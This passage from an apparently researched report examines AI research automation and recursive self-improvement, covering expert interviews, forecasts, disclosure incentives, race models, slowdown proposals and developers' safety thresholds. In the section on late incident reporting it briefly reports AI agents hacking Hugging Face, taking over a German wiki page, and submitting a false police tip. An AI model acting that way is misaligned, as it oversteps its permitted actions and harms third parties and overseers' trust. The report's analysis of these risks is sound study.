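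Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making some of this reporting compulsory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier measure that needs no law or experiment, which is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If most managers said that doubling the researchers alone would barely help, the case for a compute bottleneck would be considerably stronger.

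## What researchers and forecasters expect

Economists lack much of the data they need, so this debate relies heavily on the judgement of people who work on AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

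### Twenty-five interviews

The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. The team found seven of them by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through relevant workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. It asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at frontier developers and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits.

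Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI R&D, whether the speedup would reinforce itself, and whether companies would release the models that made it possible. They also asked how the risks compared with other AI risks and what might reduce them.

Eighteen researchers worried that automated research would amplify every other danger from AI, and 17 that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. Since 20 of the 25 ranked automated research among the gravest risks, at least 11 must have done so while doubting explosive growth.

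The study's findings on secrecy are less clear. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research models for internal use. The count in their results is lower and is the safer figure: of the only 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or government intervention.

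The most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy was that a released model would also help competitors. The second most common was that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. One former employee of a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Ten participants, however, mentioned that companies need revenue and investment, which makes holding a model back expensive. Anthropic has since kept better models for internal use while selling Claude.

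### Inside and outside the companies

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a scientist at a frontier developer expected change to be gradual and visible.

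Both groups had explanations for the difference. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched one argument after another against further progress turn out to be false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and one PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics said that companies have investors to impress. Participants also noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, in which case the gap in opinion would partly reflect who works where, and not only what they have seen there.

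All the participants at frontier developers said their colleagues regularly discussed RSI. One said leaders themselves raised the worries and encouraged staff to think about them. Altman and Zuckerberg had publicly mentioned self-improving AI shortly before these interviews.

A professor from China said that Chinese companies were focused on applications and making money, and that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away. Around the same time, Alibaba's chief executive publicly set out a path to AI that upgrades itself, so the professor's impression may not apply to the companies' leaders.

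The 80% who ranked automated research among the top risks are a share of the 25 people interviewed, not of AI researchers in general. People who write about RSI, or who agree to discuss it for an hour, have probably thought about it more than most. Even if the 25 had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, and comparisons between the seven company researchers and nine academics are even less reliable. Field also devised the answer categories alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are much better evidence that concern about RSI extends well beyond campaigners, and of why informed people disagree.

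In July 2026, a much larger group signed a letter from employees of frontier developers. According to Fist and colleagues, the letter entails that these companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, though its signatories were also self-selected.

### Why new evidence may not settle it

Toner and colleagues found a similar split at their July 2025 workshop, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some participants expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people. Others expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some key areas. They often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently, and the workshop's report describes four such pictures:

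- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and the boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. Progress becomes so fast that remaining bottlenecks soon give way.
- **Fizzle.** Automation spreads in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI takes over coding and running experiments but not, for example, devising new research programmes. People remain closely involved, and they limit the pace.
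- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but researchers keep finding that the next advance needs a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make.

All four could look similar in the early years, when AI does more of the work each month and research speeds up. Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could blame a lack of general intelligence, while an optimist about the speed of progress could blame poor software that engineers would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, the optimist sees the remaining tasks as closer to automation. The sceptic replies that the automated tasks were the ones that are easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

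The reaction to METR's November report on Anthropic followed this pattern. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some prominent people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill. Others, including staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also speaking for themselves, complained of a lack of rigour or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) drew attention to METR's close ties to the industry and to the evidence Anthropic had redacted. Publishing that evidence would answer some of these complaints, but a doubling of pace would still be consistent with all four pictures.

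Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. They suggest watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to generating ideas, and finally to setting strategy. But evidence about the most advanced of these skills may appear only shortly before full automation. People still seem to do most of the advanced work, since OpenAI's specialists credited human colleagues with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. If developers' researchers stopped finding new kinds of work as AI took over their old work, that would be evidence against the "expanding pie" scenario.

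Workshop participants also disagreed about what automated AI research would mean for other fields. Some thought it obvious that AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the physical world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes the related point that artificial training data works well for tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and coding. A delay in mastering other fields could give governments time to respond, even after a developer had automated its own research.

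### The sceptics' case

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, expects AI to assist researchers for years without making big creative leaps. A PhD student in the interview study suggested why such leaps may be hard to automate. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The valuable ideas are also exceptions, and machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

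AI's recent mathematical discoveries make it hard to argue that AI cannot be original at all. They are weaker evidence about its research judgement, because researchers can check a proof line by line but cannot check a decision to use a year's compute on an untested idea in the same way. The sceptics' argument is strongest for such decisions, and outsiders have barely tested how well AI makes them.

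Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, objects to the evidence Anthropic offered in June. He thinks a rising share of AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He expects AI to keep progressing and is open to its speeding up, but sees no sign of a singularity. His reading of the code counts was fair. METR's later estimate is harder to dismiss in the same way because it concerns how fast the models improved, although a doubling is still a long way from a singularity.

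*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, as saying he is "not that RSI pilled", meaning less convinced about recursive self-improvement than some others. He gave no argument there. In the same article, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, points to shortages of data and compute.

Other sceptics accept that AI is improving itself but deny that this will become a runaway process. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects a year or more of rapid progress without a fast takeoff. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues found. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

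Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. They want to know how institutions could safely shorten such delays.

The argument that institutions will slow the process is more about the effects of RSI than about whether it will happen. Institutions would slow RSI least inside the AI companies where it begins, because a company can change its own research methods without waiting for a regulator to approve a trial. Kapoor and colleagues say they take RSI seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most RSI forecasts, and they plan regular tests. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance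 on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

### Clark's 60% and Aguirre's alarm

Jack Clark of Anthropic, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He agrees with sceptics that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", but thinks it may not need to. In his account, the field mostly advances when researchers make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it, and make it bigger again, while ideas as important as the transformer are rare. AI that was good at this routine work could therefore keep improving itself, though more slowly than if it were inventive.

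Clark relies on public evidence, so outsiders can check his reasoning. On CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. These results support his claim that AI can automate much of AI engineering. He says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate, and his 60% estimate depends on that.

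The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a second figure from Clark, a 30% chance by 2027. If both figures refer to the end of the year, they imply a chance of a little over 40% that it will happen in 2028, given that it has not happened by the end of 2027. Clark is forecasting what AI will be able to do, and he told Axios that someone would be able to tell such a system to make a better version of itself, which it would do autonomously. Anthropic could build that system and never give it the instruction, and its statement to investors about full autonomy suggests it would withhold the instruction for now.

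Physics professor Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute objects to giving that instruction at all. His "worst idea" verdict, quoted in the headline of Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), is about how bad the outcome could be and does not depend on Clark's odds being right. Even a 10% chance of losing control of AI would be alarming. Sceptics who think full RSI is unlikely therefore answer his objection only if they think it is very unlikely, or that people would keep control.

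### Whose forecasts have held up

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

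| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
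| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts of the two test scores were higher than most people's but still far too low. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. His forecasts missed partly because he set them about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster trend continued.

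This record supports the company researchers who said they had seen past objections fail, and it is a good reason to discount confident claims that AI will soon stall. It does not support every optimistic forecast, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Kapoor and colleagues' view would also predict this combination of fast progress in capabilities and slow economic change.

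The table contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. Faster general progress raises scores in both mathematics and coding and probably helps revenue, so underestimating that progress could by itself produce most of the misses. None of these questions was about RSI. Forecasters could beat their rivals by assuming that a steep trend would continue, but an intelligence explosion would break from the trend, so their success is only modest evidence that they are right about an explosion.

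Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders predict will happen within six months tends to take six to 18 months. Applying this to Clark's forecast would give a date between the end of 2028 and 2034. The rule comes from much shorter forecasts, so this is a rough guide at best, but even the later date is within the careers of most people now working on AI.

Forecasts of RSI itself are rarer and harder to score. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for the probability that progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on AI R&D tasks by 2027. The answers can be scored only if that condition is met. Musk's prediction of full automation at xAI no later than 2027 will be easier to score if xAI lets outsiders see how much of the work its staff still do.

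## How competition affects what is disclosed

Whether xAI lets outsiders see that much depends partly on what it would gain or lose by doing so. Economists have studied this choice in ordinary companies since the early 1980s, and their results help explain why frontier developers publish some facts about RSI eagerly, others late and some not at all.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the basic result on voluntary disclosure in 1981. Suppose each company has measured its progress on a scale from 0 to 100, and investors know this. A company can publish its true figure or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If every company said nothing, investors would value each of them at the average, 50, so every company above 50 would do better to publish. Investors would then value the silent ones at 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This continues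 until practically every company has published, because investors take silence as a sign of the worst possible figure.

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that the chain stops early if disclosure lowers a company's value, for instance by helping competitors. If the loss is 20 points, a company with progress *x* is worth *x* − 20 after publishing. If companies below a cut-off *t* stay silent, investors value them at the average for that group, *t*/2. A company exactly at the cut-off is worth the same either way, so *t* − 20 = *t*/2, which makes *t* 40. Companies below 40 therefore stay silent, and investors value them all at 20. Even a company at 39 does better by staying silent, because publishing would leave it worth 19.

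In this example, the cut-off is twice the cost. At a cost of 5, only companies below 10 stay silent, and at a cost of 50 or more, no company publishes. A developer that could prove its progress without showing rivals how it got there would have much less reason to stay silent.

The chain also stops early if investors are unsure whether a company has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. When a company says nothing, investors cannot tell whether it has had no accidents or is hiding several.

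### Harm to outsiders, and a second audience

Investors punish silence only about things that affect the value of their shares. Suppose a developer privately believes that its research carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe for the public. Unless victims could sue or regulators stepped in, the company would pay for little of that harm. A catastrophe big enough to end the stock market would ruin its shareholders too, but holding another company's shares would not protect them, so the risk hardly affects the developer's share price. The developer can therefore stay silent about the danger without its share price falling, since investors have little reason to sell and the other people at risk own no shares.

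Progress towards RSI is different because investors do care about it, but so do regulators, and the same news that attracts investors can alarm regulators. Return to the scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that publishing doesn't help rivals at all. Regulators who see proof of progress above 80, however, impose delays that cost the company 60 points. One stable outcome is that companies below about 43 stay silent and so do those above 80. Investors value the silent companies at their average, which is also about 43. A company at 100 would be worth only 40 if it published, so it prefers to be mistaken for a laggard. (Everyone might still publish if investors assumed that any silent company was at 0, so the result depends on what people expect.)

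### Racing to the precipice

Disclosure also changes how rivals behave. *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this effect among teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

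The table applies this to two teams. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team thinks losing to the other is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Leader's safety if capabilities are 0.90 and 0.85 | Leader's safety if they are 0.90 and 0.20 | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
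| Its own capability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 0.05 | 0.70 | 67% |

When both teams know they are nearly level, the one behind can win by dropping its safety to zero if the leader's safety exceeds its lead. A leader that is ahead by 0.05 must therefore keep its safety at or below 0.05 to be sure of winning, which makes disaster almost certain. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

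Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information makes the race more dangerous, and that extra teams and greater hostility between them can too. In a two-team example, the average risk is no higher when each team knows its rival's capability than when it knows only its own, but the added knowledge makes close races much more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a close race, so publishing a figure that shows how fast one of them is moving could do harm, even if the figure is accurate and published with good intentions.

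Unlike the teams in the example, real developers don't all stop at the same point, and they can damage their reputations before they get there. The teams in the example also learn only about each other's capabilities. If they could see each other's safety work, each might be reassured that the other was not skipping precautions. Publishing how fast research is going may therefore have the opposite effect on a rival from publishing safeguards.

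### What developers publish and what they keep back

Given these incentives, developers can be expected to keep their methods secret, since methods help rivals most, and to publicise progress, except to people who might restrict it. They are also likely to be vague about where RSI leads, because vagueness does them little harm and a precise statement could alarm people or bind the company. Finally, they can be expected to be slow to disclose bad news that outsiders don't know about.

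OpenAI practically confirmed the first prediction in September, when it promised to stay open about its progress towards RSI "while balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". It published how long its agents worked and how often they succeeded, information that would not help a rival build better agents. Anthropic's June essay likewise gave the speedup that Claude achieved on training code but not the changes that produced it.

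Developers can also have a better motive than commercial advantage for keeping their methods secret. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on the grounds that the details would help other developers go faster. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, because a developer with either one would hide the same facts. According to *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, most of the downsides of transparency so far have been commercial, as long as companies don't release the models themselves.

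Developers have publicised progress, but their tone has varied with the audience. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its work. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Both statements can be true, since Amodei was describing the whole industry and gave no number, but the risk report was much less alarming.

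Anthropic's critics see the clearest case of publicity in the timing of its June essay, published three days after the company submitted its confidential draft prospectus. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers suspected an attempt to stir up excitement before the share sale. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the essay includes staff remarks from May, so Anthropic was probably preparing it before it filed. Clark gave a different reason in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, saying that the company wanted to reach lawmakers before they began hearing about RSI in earnest. Anthropic may have meant the essay for both investors and officials.

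Neither Anthropic's June essay nor OpenAI's two September publications give a probability of catastrophe. Caution could explain the omission, but so could ignorance, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability. Still, some people at the companies, including Amodei, have given a number.

Some disclosures contradict the predictions, such as OpenAI's admission that it cannot yet reach full RSI safely and Anthropic's figure for the small share of its compute that goes to safety. But both describe general conditions that critics already suspected, so the companies would have hidden little by staying silent.

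### Late news

Incidents are a better test, because outsiders often don't know that one has happened. They also help to distinguish protecting technical knowledge from other motives for secrecy, since a rival learns little about building AI from hearing that another developer's agent misbehaved.

In early September, days before OpenAI published its research figures, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. Kahn reported that OpenAI had not disclosed this. OpenAI had revealed in July that its agents hacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could have disclosed that incident itself. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. He wanted one, and said other companies lacked one too. Without such a policy, outsiders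 can't conclude from a lack of reports that no serious incidents occurred.

Anthropic's longest known delay in reporting an incident involved a false tip about an unsolved murder, which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July. The website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic described the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions its models took on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

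The delay fits the prediction, but part of it came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so that part wasn't concealment. Anthropic also published the case itself and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The incentive may work at an earlier stage, since a company that expects embarrassing findings has less reason to pay for a thorough search, and a slow search delays public disclosure just as a slow announcement does.

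### The resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8. In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately.

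Two of his colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models, said that the more senior employees were generally more worried.

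If Coxon is right about the executives, this is direct evidence of vagueness about end states. Axios journalists also say that dozens of insiders they spoke to over several months sounded increasingly frightened. But Hubinger's figure is no higher than the range Amodei had already given publicly. The difference seems to lie more in what Anthropic puts in its formal documents than in what its leaders will admit when asked.

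Coxon's warnings are harder to dismiss as another advertisement. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had some financial interest through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead it to skip oversight steps later. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pressing on. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, teams respond to what they believe about their rivals, so an exaggerated belief would do as much damage as an accurate one.

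### Offers to slow down

If a race makes everyone less safe, developers could respond by slowing down together. They have made several offers to do so, nearly all with conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Nolan. In June the company offered to slow down or pause temporarily if others did the same.

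Amodei and Pachocki both signed Pacing the Frontier, a July staff petition to the US government. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. On September 4, the state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws went further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), which called on the developers themselves to coordinate.

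Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's resignation. He argued that developers must slow how fast models improve, without halting training, and proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of SpaceX and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed him within nine hours.

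| Who | When (2026) | What they offered or endorsed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June | A slowdown or temporary pause | Other developers at or near the frontier do the same, verifiably |
| Pachocki (OpenAI) | September 6 | Withholding further scaling "as needed" | OpenAI's own judgement of safety |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | September 12 | Embedded evaluators | None |
| Amodei | September 12 | Limits on the rate of progress | Agreement among developers, some government support, and no loss of the lead over China |
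| Altman (OpenAI) | September | Pacing, and embedded evaluators | No need to wait for a law |
| Musk (SpaceX) | September 12 | "Dario is right" | None stated |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | September 12 | The general direction | Details still to be worked out |

The only firm commitments are to let evaluators in. Nobody named a speed, a date or a model they would delay. Musk's agreement was still a surprise, because in June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and gave as one reason that Musk would never take part. But Musk agreed only with an essay. He did not commit to slowing down, and his company had promised a new model every month.

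Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This would relieve some of the pressure to impress investors. It also postpones the prospectus, in which OpenAI would have to disclose information it can otherwise withhold.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal would look like an attempt to have regulators protect them from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept everyone in their current positions would benefit the leader most, which is a reason to let someone else set the terms but doesn't make the danger less real.

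Governments were much less receptive to a slowdown. Four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that "we can't pause" because China would not. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

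### Why everything turns on verification

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), everyone may be safer if all AI companies slow down, but a company that slows alone falls behind, and one that secretly continues while the others slow gains the most. A promise to slow down if others do means little unless each company can see what the others are doing.

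How quickly companies could catch a cheat matters too. Suppose an agreement is meant to last 24 months. A company that secretly breaks it gains one point for every month before the others notice. After that everyone races again, and the company loses one point a month compared with keeping the agreement. If the others notice after 3 months, it gains 3 points and loses 21, but if they take 15 months, it gains 15 and loses only 9. In this example, the company gains overall if it goes undetected for more than 12 months. With RSI that threshold would be shorter, because each month's secret progress would speed up the next.

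Anthropic explained in June that detection is hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and the chips they use have many other purposes. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have used tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. But a company can pause one model and continue with others, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra. An inspector who checked only the restricted model would have missed the work on the others.

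Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could confirm that a company was following its commitments without publishing its methods. In Verrecchia's terms, this lowers the cost of disclosure, so more companies should be willing to disclose. It might also avoid the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman identified, if evaluators told rivals about a company's safeguards but not its progress. However, the company being examined controls what the public learns, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows. Evaluators who work by invitation also can't check a developer that doesn't invite them, and China has not accepted any proposal for placing them in Chinese companies.

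The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible international deals by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, followed by testing models before release and then a "speed limit" on RSI. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* adds that he considered a full pause the hardest. Inspectors can test a finished model for dangerous knowledge, but to enforce a speed limit they would need to follow research inside the company as it happened and agree on how to measure its pace.

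In November Amodei proposed that American law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He called a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, but said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it does require Anthropic to reach and announce a conclusion that would destroy its business.

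### Whether competition has opened the companies up

Amodei thinks competition can improve companies' behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and he gives no figures for how often it has worked.

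The order of events gives him some support. In June, Anthropic published figures on AI's role in its research. OpenAI published its own in September, saying it wanted to encourage a norm of disclosure. Each has published more since, and both have drawn on Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which makes their figures easier to compare. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning fits this well, because once one developer publishes a figure, people wonder why its closest rival hasn't.

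OpenAI has also said that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards RSI. A company that finds disclosure useful but worries about helping its rivals would want such a rule, since they would have to publish too. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that reports its own progress has some choice over how to measure it, while an audit can reveal things the company would rather not publish.

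The opposite argument is that competition can lead a company to hide its product's faults. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. The comparison is harsh, since nobody has shown that an AI developer concealed a known fault of that kind. But Boeing's customers could at least compare published figures for range and fuel use, and those figures did not reveal the fault.

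Competition has made Anthropic and OpenAI more open about how much research their agents do, because staff, investors and customers reward the company with the better figures. There is no comparable reward for reporting the most incidents, and the German wiki page became public without OpenAI's help. Amodei's method could encourage companies to disclose incidents only if recruits began to turn down offers from those that were slow to admit them. He concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that a company's lead speeds up its competitors.

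## What safety rules and laws require developers to report

Rules can make developers report facts they would gain nothing by publishing. Developers work under two sets of rules, their own safety frameworks and laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks deal with AI R&D directly, but a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. The laws are harder to avoid, but they require very little reporting about AI R&D automation.

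### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all treat a model's ability to do AI research as dangerous if it is high enough. The table compares the versions from April 2025 (OpenAI), September 2025 (Google DeepMind) and July 2026 (Anthropic).

| Developer and level | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
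|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As much help as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI R&D, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighter security and a safety review, which also covers large-scale internal deployment |
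| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost | The same review, with stronger security |
| Anthropic | AI can replace all the company's research staff at up to about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review |

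If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well below OpenAI's speed threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had crossed it.

Doubling the rate of progress, as Anthropic's threshold requires, would probably take more than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. The doubling must also be plausibly due to automation, so a company that achieved it by buying chips would not meet the threshold. Anthropic therefore has to work out how much of its progress comes from AI, which is the hardest part to measure.

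### Rivals and the duty to stop

OpenAI's Critical level is the only one in the table that requires a halt, and the company has not said what would end it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on an online forum, argues that OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough or what makes a research agent "superhuman". OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing a standard that it already meets.

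OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised that before relaxing them it would confirm that the risks had actually changed. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and to announce the adjustment, so the public would at least know that standards were falling.

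Anthropic has committed to delaying development in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a strong case for safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither case seems to apply now, because OpenAI is close behind and no developer claims to have solved alignment. The commitment doesn't cover a close race against careless rivals, which is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company.

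Google DeepMind has made a vaguer reservation, that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### How Anthropic's threshold moved

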